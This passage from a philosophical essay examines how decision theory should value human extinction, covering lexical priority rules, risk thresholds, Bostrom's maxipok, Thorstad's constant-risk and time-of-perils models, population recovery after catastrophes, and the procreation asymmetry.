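where r is the probability of extinction (1 minus the chance of survival) and w is, as before, the expected value of everything else. She chooses the option with the lower r and uses w only to break ties.

### Dropping continuity

The rule violates continuity because it never ranks a gamble that risks extinction as exactly equal to a safe outcome. Let A be survival with the technology's gain of 0.01 units, B survival without it, and C extinction. A gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise has an extinction probability of 1 − p and an expected gain of 0.01p units, while both are zero for B. Continuity requires some p strictly between 0 and 1 at which the gamble and B are equally good. But whenever p is below 1, the gamble carries some risk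 of extinction and B carries none, so the rule ranks B higher. The gamble ranks higher only when p is 1 and that risk is gone.

The other three axioms survive. She can compare any two pairs, and the order is transitive for the same reason that the order of words in a dictionary is. To test independence, suppose that she prefers X to Y because X has the lower extinction risk. Now put each of them into a lottery that yields it with probability q and some third option otherwise. The extinction risks of the two lotteries differ by

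q × (r(X) − r(Y))

which has the same sign as r(X) − r(Y), so the lottery containing X still ranks higher. If X and Y had equal risks, the same reasoning would apply to w.

Valuing extinction at −∞ fails this test. It ranks certain survival above an even chance of extinction. But mixing each of these half and half with certain extinction produces lotteries with a 50% and a 75% risk of extinction, and both are worth −∞. Ordered pairs still rank the 50% risk as better.

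In *Morality Under Risk* (2018), Chad Lee-Stronach calls such ties the permissiveness problem. He imagines an official who puts public safety above passengers' enjoyment of a faster ride and must decide whether to raise a speed limit. If a pedestrian's death is infinitely bad and either choice might cause one, the choices tie and she may make either. In *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), Martin Smith describes a doctor choosing among three drugs that might kill the patient, and shows that ordered pairs favour the safest. Both philosophers write about individual deaths, but their arithmetic also applies to extinction because it uses only the probabilities.

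### A model of the precautionary principle

Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel have developed a lexical rule for catastrophes to make the precautionary principle usable. Under a well-known version of that principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. This version doesn't specify which measure they should choose.

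Martin Peterson and Stefánsson argued that no decision rule could capture the precautionary principle coherently. One problem is that a regulator who assesses chemicals one at a time may approve them all, yet have to ban the whole set if she assesses them together, even when the chemicals don't interact. They assumed that better prospects elsewhere can make up for some increase in the probability of catastrophe. Bartha, DesRoches and Steel reject this assumption, which is related to continuity but weaker.

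Their model gives every outcome two utilities. One of them, u₁, is −1 if the outcome lies beyond a "harm threshold", the line between catastrophes and everything else, and 0 if it does not. The other, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. Their expected values are

EU₁(A) = Σ p(sᵢ | A) × u₁(A, sᵢ)

EU₂(A) = Σ p(sᵢ | A) × u₂(A, sᵢ)

where A is an option, each sᵢ is a possible state of the world, and p(sᵢ | A) is the probability of that state if the planner chooses A. She picks the option with the higher EU₁ and uses EU₂ to break ties. Since u₁ is −1 in a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, EU₁ is just minus the probability of catastrophe. If extinction is the only catastrophe, the planner is comparing the pairs (r, w) again.

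Steel and Bartha also allow for several equally bad catastrophes, in which case the planner minimises their expected number. Extinction, however, can happen only once. They call a catastrophe "terminal" if nothing that happens afterwards makes any difference, and the planner minimises the probability of such a catastrophe, as in Bostrom's maxipok rule. Because this is the probability over the long run, the planner may accept a technology that adds a one-in-a-million risk of extinction today if it will later remove a two-in-a-million risk of extinction by an asteroid.

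The defence of the model is partly practical. In many high-stakes decisions, nobody knows the probabilities and utilities well enough to calculate an expected value, or even to say whether continuity holds, but the planner still has to act. To apply a lexical rule, the planner needs only to judge which option makes catastrophe less likely. Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that the true ranking of risky prospects is lexical, but he accepts that people who use the model may sometimes do better than those who attempt a full calculation.

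The philosopher Hans Jonas reached a similar prohibition without using numbers. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that humanity has an unconditional duty to exist, so nobody may gamble with its existence. He thought an individual's right to suicide was debatable, but that humanity has no such right. Jonas's ban avoids the technical problems of infinite utilities, but it doesn't settle how likely extinction must be before an act counts as a gamble with humanity's existence. People could hardly act at all if any probability counted, and if only a serious probability counts, someone has to decide how high that is.

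### Where catastrophe begins

The harm threshold causes problems when harm comes in degrees. Stefánsson imagines a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown early in the Covid-19 pandemic. It regards x patients needing intensive care as a catastrophe, and its experts agree that without a lockdown there will be at most x − 1. A big enough economic gain would then justify avoiding a lockdown. Then an unreliable expert puts the figure at x. Because he might be right, no economic gain can now justify avoiding a lockdown, even though his estimate is only one patient above the other experts' maximum.

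Extinction looks like a better place to draw a line, since humanity either dies out or does not. Stefánsson allows that extinction may differ in kind from a narrow escape, but he also notes that if extinction is bad because it means fewer people will ever live, it is one end of a scale. An extinction after ten more births would then be barely better than one before them.

Humanity will die out eventually, so the risk of extinction over all time, r, is 1 for every option, and all options tie on it. To use the rule, a planner has to minimise the risk before some date. If she chooses the year 3000, postponing extinction from 2999 to 3001 outranks every other good, while postponing it from 3001 by another million years counts only as a tie-breaker. No date seems important enough to justify that difference.

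A lexical rule for existential catastrophe is even harder to defend, because such a catastrophe means losing "most" of humanity's future value, and that is a matter of degree. A planner who gave these losses lexical priority would refuse any benefit that even slightly raised the risk of permanently losing 51% of that value, but might risk permanently losing 49% for a large enough benefit.

### No risk, or only certainty

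Even with a sharp line around extinction, the planner has to decide what to do about small probabilities. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) argues that a lexical rule can handle them in only three ways, all bad. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith made a similar argument against absolute moral prohibitions in 2006. Neither paper is about extinction. Huemer's main examples are an absolute ban on punishing innocent people and Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music.

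A planner could refuse to accept any added risk of extinction. Huemer objects that almost any action has some chance of causing almost any result. For example, if punishing the innocent is absolutely wrong and every risk of it counts, courts can never punish anyone.

Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. Some of them went to court. CERN's safety review replied that similar collisions had occurred naturally many times in Earth's history without harm, and the courts dismissed the claims. Stefánsson thinks the courts were right, but he doubts that anyone could be completely certain that the critics were wrong. If the experiment raised the probability of extinction at all, a lexical planner would have had to abandon it, whatever physicists hoped to learn.

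The planner would also rarely get to use her tie-breaker, because the probability of extinction can take any value between 0 and 1, and two options will hardly ever have exactly the same one. She would reject a concert hall, however much people would enjoy the music, because its money and engineers could go into tracking asteroids instead. Huemer similarly concluded that putting Parfit's best things in life first would mean spending all charitable money on producing masterpieces, and perhaps all government money too, apart from what police, roads and so on need to make that possible. A planner who put survival first would keep farms, schools and hospitals, but only as a means to survival, since a poor and sick society can't protect itself well.

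Lee-Stronach calls this the low risk problem. Ng claimed that nobody's preferences are strictly lexicographic. For example, someone may say that food comes before everything else. If she meant it strictly, she would give up her home and all her other pleasures for one more grain of rice. She probably means that having enough to eat comes first. Similarly, people who say that human survival comes first may be willing to give up a great deal to avoid a serious danger, but not to give up everything else for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk. Ng's claim is about what people want, so it can't prove that strict priority would be wrong, but it is a problem for anyone who justifies the lexical rule by appealing to people's actual preferences.

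The opposite answer is to give survival priority only when an option is certain to cause extinction. This avoids the absurd demands but makes the priority useless, since almost no option is certain to cause extinction. Even firing every nuclear weapon in the world might leave survivors. A planner who followed this rule could accept a 99.9% chance of extinction in exchange for a large enough benefit.

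### A thousand projects below the threshold

The last option Huemer considers is a risk threshold, where the planner gives survival priority only when the added risk exceeds a certain level. Most people who want a lexical rule would probably choose this version, because it rules out reckless gambles but still lets the planner build concert halls.

Suppose that the threshold is one in a million. A thousand projects come before the planner, each of which adds half that risk and brings a gain of 0.01 units. Every project passes. If the risks are independent, the probability that at least one of the projects causes extinction is

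1 − (1 − 0.0000005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05%. This is 500 times the threshold. Had someone presented the thousand projects as a single programme, the planner would have had to refuse it whatever the gain.

Lee-Stronach calls this the agglomeration problem. It conflicts with a principle that Huemer names "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which says that if each of two actions is all right whether or not you do the other, then it is all right to do both. On his blog, Fake Nous, Huemer gives the example of a court that may convict anyone who is at least 95% likely to be guilty. It convicts two people who are each 96% likely to be guilty. Each conviction is all right on its own, but the chance that at least one of the two people is innocent is 7.84%, which is more than the 5% allowed, so the convictions are absolutely wrong if they are counted as a single action.

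A finite valuation avoids this problem. If extinction counts as a loss of 10,000 units, each project has an expected loss of 0.005 units and a gain of 0.01. All thousand together have an expected loss of about 5 units and a gain of 10, so the planner accepts the projects whether she judges them one at a time or together. If extinction counts as a loss of 10 million units, she refuses them in both cases.

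The planner could add up the risks and apply the threshold to the total, but Huemer finds this rule absurd for criminal trials. Juries would need stronger and stronger proof of guilt as other juries convicted more people. Even if each jury counted only its own verdicts, one that had already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence might need more proof in its next trial than a new jury would.

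The reply is more plausible for extinction than for wrongful convictions, because all thousand projects risk the same disaster, whereas wrongful convictions harm different people. Countries also already agree on shared limits for fishing and pollution. But if Ng's guess of 0.01% a year is right, the existing risk is already a hundred times the threshold. The planner could count only the risks that people add from now on, but two of the projects would use up almost the whole allowance. She would then have to refuse every further risk, as she would with no threshold.

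Another reply applies the threshold to each person separately. A criminal justice system is almost certain to punish some innocent people, but each innocent person runs only a small risk. Huemer objects with a case in which a soldier can end a war in two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If no one may be exposed to more than a 10% risk, he must destroy a city. For extinction, the reply fails even without such an example, because each project endangers everyone alive, so each person's risk from the thousand projects is also about 0.05%.

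### Sharp and vague thresholds

Since every option carries some background risk, a planner might apply the threshold to the difference between the options in front of her. She could treat two options as equally safe whenever their extinction risks differ by less than one in a million. Take three options:

| Option | Added risk of extinction | Gain in units |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.6 in a million | 1 |
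| Z | 1.2 in a million | 2 |

She prefers Y to X because Y brings a larger gain and the difference in risk is too small to matter. She prefers Z to Y for the same reason. But the risks of Z and X differ by more than one in a million, so she prefers X to Z. Her preferences are circular, which violates transitivity as well as continuity.

The planner can avoid the circle by measuring every risk from a fixed starting point, such as the level of risk without any of the projects. But Stefánsson shows that, with a precise threshold, a tiny increase in a risk's probability can then mean that no benefit would justify taking it. Suppose the warnings about the collider had left everyone's estimate of the risk just below the threshold, and one more professor then came out in support of Rössler. If this raised the estimate just above the threshold, the planner would have to abandon the experiment, however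 great its benefits.

A vague threshold, somewhere around one in a million, looks more reasonable. In Stefánsson's example, God offers a government a higher national income in return for a slightly higher risk of extinction, then makes a series of further offers, each with a little more of both. If no single small step can take a risk from negligible to serious, the government should prefer each offer to the one before. Yet the last offer is clearly too dangerous to prefer to the first. Either the government's preferences form a circle, or there are two neighbouring offers, neither of which it may choose. Stefánsson calls this a trilemma between extreme sensitivity to trivial differences, circular choices and paralysis.

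He thinks defenders of the lexical model would probably accept the extreme sensitivity. This is consistent, but it removes the reason for having a threshold, which was to stop trivial risks from overriding everything else.

### Ignoring what is too unlikely

Lee-Stronach combines ordered pairs with a threshold below which officials ignore probabilities, on the grounds that officials who investigated every far-fetched theory would make slow and inaccurate decisions and leave the public less safe. The right threshold is therefore the one that best serves officials' priorities when they follow it as a rule. It varies with the stakes, the evidence and the time available.

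He also defines the threshold as a ratio. The official ignores a possibility if it is far less likely than the most likely alternative, for example if the odds against it are longer than 99 to 1. She then recalculates the probabilities of the remaining possibilities. She always keeps the most likely possibility, so she never ignores all of them.

Lee-Stronach's solution to the agglomeration problem depends on what sort of risk the official cares about. Sometimes it matters who bears a risk, because it would be unfair to put a disproportionate share on one group. But if a danger affects everyone equally, she may care only about the total chance that it happens. His example is a catastrophic nuclear disaster, and extinction fits at least as well. An official who considers the thousand projects together should therefore refuse the programme if her threshold is one in a million, because the total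 risk is 0.05%. Lee-Stronach notes that this solution covers only choices made at one time, so projects that arrive one by one need a different treatment.

Lee-Stronach's reason for ignoring small risks covers only people who can't assess such risks well or don't have time to. It doesn't cover a government that has carefully measured a risk of one in two million. He concedes that the low risk problem might return for agents more capable than we are, but for extinction it might return as soon as risk assessment improved.

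### A ceiling on everything else

*Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) offers another defence, which keeps continuity. It uses orthodox expected utility theory to support the claim that saving a life always comes before preventing any number of mild headaches. Each extra headache prevented adds less value than the last, and the total has a ceiling below the value of a life.

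In an example from Lee-Stronach's thesis, saving a life is worth 10 units, and curing any number of headaches is worth less than 10. A donation that is certain to save a life is therefore better than any donation that only cures headaches. But a donation with only a 1% chance of saving a life has an expected value of 0.1 units, so the donor should instead cure ten thousand headaches, which is worth about 5 units.

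For extinction, suppose that D is 10,000 units and that ordinary benefits can never total more than 9,000, however many there are. No benefit could then justify certain extinction, or any added risk above 90%, but a large enough benefit could justify a small risk. This valuation is finite and limits the total value of other things. It avoids the low risk problem by allowing trades that slightly lower the chance of survival, which the lexical planner wanted to rule out.

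The approach also needs a rule for which benefits to add together. Lee-Stronach imagines that the donor who has just cured ten thousand headaches receives another $1,000. If the earlier cures count, curing more headaches is worth only about 0.001 units, so she should take the 1% chance of saving a life. If they don't count, she should cure more headaches. Neither policy is attractive. If each gift is counted separately, a donor can do more good by giving in instalments than by giving the same sum at once. If past cures always count, the value of curing a headache today may depend on how many headaches people have ever cured.

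The last of the thousand projects would likewise be worth less than the first, even if it did exactly as much for the people it helped. Martin Smith objects that this places different values on different people's wellbeing. Extinction raises a further problem that headaches don't, because much of what it would destroy is the ordinary welfare of future people. If the value of ordinary welfare can't exceed 9,000 units, someone has to explain why losing all of it would be a loss of 10,000.

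### Abnormal risks

Martin Smith also accepts that some risks are negligible, but he argues that we shouldn't identify them by their probability. Suppose that in a pile of ten million identical pills, ten are poisoned and the rest cure headaches. Someone who ignores risks below one in five million is thinking of giving a friend a pill at random. The chance of poison is one in a million, which is above her threshold, so she shouldn't. But if she treats each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, and she can ignore all ten. If she divides up the harmless pills as well, she can ignore every possible outcome and has nothing left to base her decision on. Lee-Stronach's ratio stops her from ignoring every outcome, but the answer can still depend on how finely she divides them. A planner could likewise divide extinction by the day it might happen, so that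 each day's risk was negligible.

Smith's alternative, "normic" risk, depends on how much explanation an outcome would need if it occurred. If a sober driver in a sound car had a fatal accident on a short trip to the pharmacy, there would have to be a special explanation, such as failed brakes. The accident would be abnormal, so the driver may ignore the risk. Drawing a poisoned pill at random needs no special explanation, so that risk is never negligible, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned. Treating each poisoned pill as a separate outcome doesn't make the risk negligible, because drawing any particular pill is just as normal as drawing any other.

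This lets him answer the argument for continuity that uses the example of crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill. On his view, death is a normal result of a lottery that offers $10 at some risk of dying, but not of crossing a street, so someone can consistently refuse the lottery and cross the street.

Smith's distinction, which he draws for lives and headaches, also applies to the collider. Many similar collisions have occurred naturally, so a black hole that swallowed the Earth would need an extraordinary explanation, and physicists could ignore the possibility. But if a laboratory picked one sample at random from a billion, one of which would kill everyone, the planner could not ignore the risk. She would have to avoid it however many ordinary goods she had to give up. The low-risk problem therefore remains wherever extinction would need no explanation beyond bad luck.

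Smith's measure removes the conflict between judging projects separately and judging them together. The abnormality of "at least one of these disasters happens" equals that of the least abnormal disaster. If the planner may ignore each of the thousand disasters, she may therefore ignore the possibility that any of them happens. But the same would be true of 1.4 million such projects, which together would have about an even chance of causing extinction. Smith admits that a probable outcome can count as negligible under his framework, which he finds troubling. He suggests requiring more abnormality when the stakes are high, and he claims only that people may ignore negligible risks, not that they must. For extinction, a stricter requirement would help only if it also stopped the planner from ignoring the risks of some individual projects.

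### Many governments over centuries

Suppose that 200 governments each approve ten projects a year, and each project adds half of a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. Together, these 2,000 projects add a risk of about 0.1% a year. The chance that such projects cause extinction would be nearly 10% over a century and about 50% over 693 years, even if no government ever approved a project above the threshold.

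Any threshold that each government applies to one project at a time fails here, whether it is a fixed probability or one of Lee-Stronach's ratios. Smith's measure also fails if each disaster would be abnormal, since adding more projects never makes the total less abnormal. Lee-Stronach's reason for having a threshold supports a stricter rule. He wants the rule that works best when people follow it, and a rule that gives humanity an even chance of extinction within 700 years clearly isn't the best one for a planner who puts survival first. But governments would have to lower the threshold as the number of projects grew, so they would need to know roughly how many projects others would approve in future centuries.

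If ordinary benefits are capped, the risks from different governments can be added together, so the approach can account for the total. The governments would still have to agree on how to count benefits across countries and generations. Each could also accept a small risk of extinction for a large enough benefit, so survival would not have lexical priority.

The strict rule of Bartha, DesRoches and Steel also works over centuries. If every government refuses any project that raises the long-run risk of extinction, the added risks can't accumulate. But governments would then have to turn down even a project that would cure a terrible disease, unless humanity would be at least as likely to survive with the cure as without it. To accept this, they would need a good reason to think that no benefit could make up for even a tiny added risk of extinction. The technical replies don't provide one,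 and Smith says explicitly that he is not trying to show that anything has lexical priority over anything else.

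## Arguments for a very large but finite value

The finite valuation avoids the ties of the infinite valuation and the extreme demands of the lexical one, but anyone who holds it needs a figure for D, the badness of extinction. This requires estimating how many people would live if humanity survived, how good their lives would be, and how likely those lives are. Even people who agree about ethics can reach figures that differ by many orders of magnitude.

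### Counting future lives

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom gave the best-known estimates of how many people could live. For his lowest figure he left out space travel. He supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for a century:

10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

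Nick Bostrom estimated that the future would contain at least 10³⁴ years of human life if people settle the parts of the universe they can reach. If future minds run mostly on computers, his estimate rises to at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or about 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

With about eight billion people alive, one unit in the technology example is roughly 8 × 10¹¹ years of life. Bostrom's Earth-bound total of 10¹⁸ years is therefore about 1.25 million units, if future lives are as good as present ones. A one-in-a-million risk of losing that much is an expected loss of 1.25 units, 125 times the technology's gain. If people settle space, the expected loss rises to about 10¹⁶ units.

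Bostrom used his lowest figure, 10¹⁶ lives, in much the same way. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would save an expected 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ lives, or 100 million. He pointed out that this reduction is worth a hundred times as much as a million lives.

These totals describe what humanity could achieve, so calculating an expected value also requires the probability of achieving them. Surviving one danger doesn't guarantee humanity a billion years, because others follow. Bostrom allowed for doubt about his highest figure, but even a 1% chance that it is right adds 10⁵⁰ lives to the expected total. Expected value reasoning in general faces the problem of whether a small chance of an enormous future should count for so much.

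### Maxipok

Bostrom concluded that anyone acting for the good of all should, at least as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a principle he called maxipok. The argument for it uses only finite values. The future could contain so many good lives that even a small change in the chance of reaching it outweighs almost anything else.

Maxipok, however, does not depend on the size of the future. It forbids the technology even if D is only five units, which would make the expected loss 1/2,000 of the gain. In practice it is a lexical rule, and someone who accepts it for Bostrom's reasons should drop it in cases where those reasons don't hold.

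*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a case where they fail however large the future is. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If the future without it has a value of 1, the expected values are

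without world government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

with world government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Maxipok recommends the world government, which is the worse option. The paper separates the two effects by writing the change in expected value as

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

where P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, x is the action and b is the baseline. Here the first part is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. Maxipok takes account of the first part only.

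If the future were a trillion times more valuable, both parts would grow by the same factor and the total would still be negative. The same reasoning applies to a technology with lasting benefits. The gain of 0.01 units looks trivial beside a large D because it happens once. If the technology instead made every future century 0.001% better, the gain would grow with the length of the future, as the loss from extinction does, and the technology would be worth its one-in-a-million risk whether D was five units or ten million.

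### Whether surviving futures are all about equally good

Maxipok would rarely go wrong if every future without a catastrophe had about the same value. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when the likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad. Forethought's paper calls this premise Dichotomy. In its strict form, futures are almost certain to be either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, and no action could produce one in between.

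Bostrom accepted something like this because he thought many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible one over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the world. The value of the future would depend on what he wanted. He might learn what is morally best and not care, or avoid finding out so that his aims wouldn't change. A subtler version of Bostrom's argument is that once people are rich enough, extra resources hardly improve their own lives, so even a weak wish to do good would direct most of their spending. But some people might want limitless wealth for its own sake, and others might have mistaken moral views and build endless temples to their god.

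Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has a ceiling. A world of a hundred billion free and happy people already seems close to the best there could be. Few people would give it up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If the ceiling is that low, most futures in which humanity survives might come near it. But badness doesn't seem to have a matching floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If people or their successors used all of them to produce suffering, the result could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny probability of this would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so someone who accepted the ceiling would have a reason to want extinction.

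The last defence is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that a future without it is nearly worthless in comparison. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. However, people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure follows the same pattern. The paper leaves the question open, and the evidence seems too thin for anyone to be confident.

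Dichotomy faces a simpler objection, which applies even if the best uses of resources are far better than the rest. Different groups might control different parts of space. If a third of the resources went to the best use and the rest were almost entirely wasted, the future would have about a third of its possible value. Its value would also be intermediate if only some societies converged on an ideal form. Since nobody can rule out such a division, Dichotomy looks doubtful.

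A defender of maxipok could still say that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects, because the effects of every other change will fade over millions of years. Forethought replies that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking each copy against the original. The first division of space might also last, because star systems may be easy to defend. Forethought considers such "lock-in" at least as likely this century as extinction, but it gives no model to support that estimate, which may be wrong. Still, a planner who gave such effects even a modest chance would have to weigh them against extinction risk, which maxipok rules out.

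### A future with constant risk

Bostrom's totals also leave out the chance that humanity dies out along the way. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad extended a simple model of this by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, each carries the same risk of extinction r, and extinction ends all value. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The value of the future is therefore

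v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

because each term is 1 − r times the one before, and such a series adds up to its first term divided by r. At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth 4v. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that someone can cut the risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, in this century only. This raises the chance of getting through the century by fr. Getting through it is worth this century's v plus the v(1 − r)/r that lies ahead, which adds up to v/r. The value of the cut is then

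fr × v/r = fv

and r has disappeared. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. The higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but also less of a future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all the risk this century is worth only one century, which is a very long way from Bostrom's figures.

The technology adds a fixed amount of risk, one in a million, so its expected cost is v/r divided by a million, and r matters a great deal:

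| Constant risk per century | Loss from extinction, in units | Expected cost of the technology | Verdict (gain 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.000005 | adopt |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.001 | adopt |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.01 | indifferent |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 0.1 | refuse |

People who think humanity is in great danger usually think it should take fewer risks. Ord, for example, estimated the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. But if that level of risk were permanent, humanity's future would be short whatever anyone did, and there would be little reason to give up present benefits to protect it.

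Thorstad tested whether growth would change this. If the value of each century rises linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v if the risk is 20% per century and 50v if it is 0.2%. If value rises with the square of time, the figures are 4.5v and 49,950v. The later version of his paper, *High risk, low reward*, adds cubic growth, which might happen if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed. The same cut is then worth about 60v at a 20% risk and 75 million v at 0.2%. Growth can therefore make the value enormous again, but mainly for people who already think the risk is low.

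Reducing the risk in later centuries as well doesn't add much value either, unless the reduction is large. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century forever would be worth only five-ninths of a century, while cutting it by nine-tenths would be worth 45 centuries.

### If the danger passes

The obvious reply is that the risk won't stay the same. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they acquire the technology to destroy themselves, and that those that survive it become much safer. To model this, Thorstad supposed that the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level. If V_safe is the value of a future at the lower risk, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

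fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

The first term is always less than one century. The second can be very large, because getting through this century keeps open the chance of a long, safe future. With a risk of 20% during the dangerous period, a 10% cut this century has the following values:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
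| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. *High risk, low reward* illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, she should do a great deal to survive it, because a long life may follow. If it lasts for a year, she will almost certainly die before the end, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

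Whether she should adopt the technology also depends on how long the danger lasts. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.001% per century after that, extinction in this century would destroy about 80,000 units of value, and she should refuse the technology. If the danger lasts for twenty centuries, the loss is only about 1,400 units, and she should adopt it.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explained how wisdom would reduce the danger by a large factor. Another argument is that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and get less from extra consumption. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology, which this kind of economic growth doesn't obviously control, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for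 deflecting asteroids could also direct one at the Earth. Settling other planets would protect people from natural disasters, but Ord put the total natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period.

These are good reasons not to assume that the danger will pass. However, D is an expected value, so a planner who is unsure should average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk falls to 0.001% after two centuries, and an 80% chance that it stays at 20% for ever. Her figure for D is then

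0.2 × 80,000 + 0.8 × 5 ≈ 16,000 units

which is enough to refuse the technology. To adopt it, she would have to put the chance of that sharp fall below about one in eight. Thorstad's objections may justify a figure that low, but they need to make a safe future unlikely, and showing that nobody has proved it will happen isn't enough.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Parfit's case for treating extinction as far worse than a war that kills 99% of people assumed that the survivors would recover. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, asked whether economists' models of population support that assumption. They accepted that future people count equally, and divided the share of future lives that a catastrophe would prevent by the share of present lives it would take. Extinction prevents all future lives and takes all present ones, so its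 ratio is 1. For a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, the ratio is close to zero if the population later recovers fully, but it is also 1 if the population stays 10% smaller forever.

According to Alexandrie's summary of the 2025 version, this ratio indicates how much good a little extra money can do. The reasoning is that governments already spend on each danger until another dollar would save the same share of present lives, whichever danger it went to. The dangers then differ in how much of the loss lasts. Preventing extinction is the better use of extra money only if smaller catastrophes have a ratio below 1, which requires at least some recovery.

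They looked first at disasters that kill people but leave land, buildings and machines intact, as a pandemic might. Three standard models give different answers:

- In the social determinants model, customs decide how many children people have. Survivors have families of the usual size, and the population never makes up the loss.
- In the Malthusian model, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each and so have more children, until the population is back at its limit.
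- In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh children against other things they want. A shortage of workers raises wages, so parents can afford more children, but they also lose more pay by taking time to raise them. The population may recover, or the loss may grow.

If a disaster instead destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion, as an asteroid might, none of the models predicts recovery. Each survivor has as much land and equipment as before and earns the same wage, so people have no economic reason to have larger families.

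This makes other catastrophes worse than Parfit's comparison suggests, while extinction remains just as bad. If D is 10 million units and a disaster would leave the population 10% smaller for ever, the loss would be about a million units. A one-in-100,000 risk of that disaster would then be as bad as a one-in-a-million risk of extinction.

However, the models are a weak guide to the very distant future. They describe how families respond to wages and resources, and nobody has tested them over thousands of generations. If resources eventually limit the population again, the Malthusian result applies again and the early loss hardly matters. The argument about money also fails if governments neglect extinction risk even by the standards of people alive today, because there might still be cheap ways to reduce it.

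### Whether future people add value

All these calculations count a good future life as a gain. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) surveys how dropping or changing that assumption affects the value of survival. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, so every life worth living makes the world better, and extinction is enormously bad if most future lives are good. Other theories give smaller values, negative values, or none.

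Many people think that creating a miserable person makes the world worse, but that creating a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It seems to favour extinction, since some future people will be miserable and the happiness of the others would count for nothing. Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow. In the outcomes below, the numbers are each person's lifetime welfare, and a dash means that the person never exists:

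| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | – |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

B is A plus two lives worth living, so according to the asymmetry A is not better than B. C seems better than B, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. So A can't be better than C, because then A would also be better than B. But C is A plus one miserable life and one happy life, so on this view adding happy people can cancel out something bad.

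The asymmetry also implies that adding a life worth living can cancel out something good. Suppose that Afryea could exist alone with a welfare of 5, or have a welfare of 6 in a world where Beom-seok also exists, with a welfare of 1. The second outcome is better for Afryea and adds a life worth living. But a third outcome, in which both have 5, is better than the second, and the asymmetry implies that it is not better than the first. So the second outcome isn't better than the first either, even though Afryea is better off in it. In the same way, survival might bring other benefits and still be no better than extinction.

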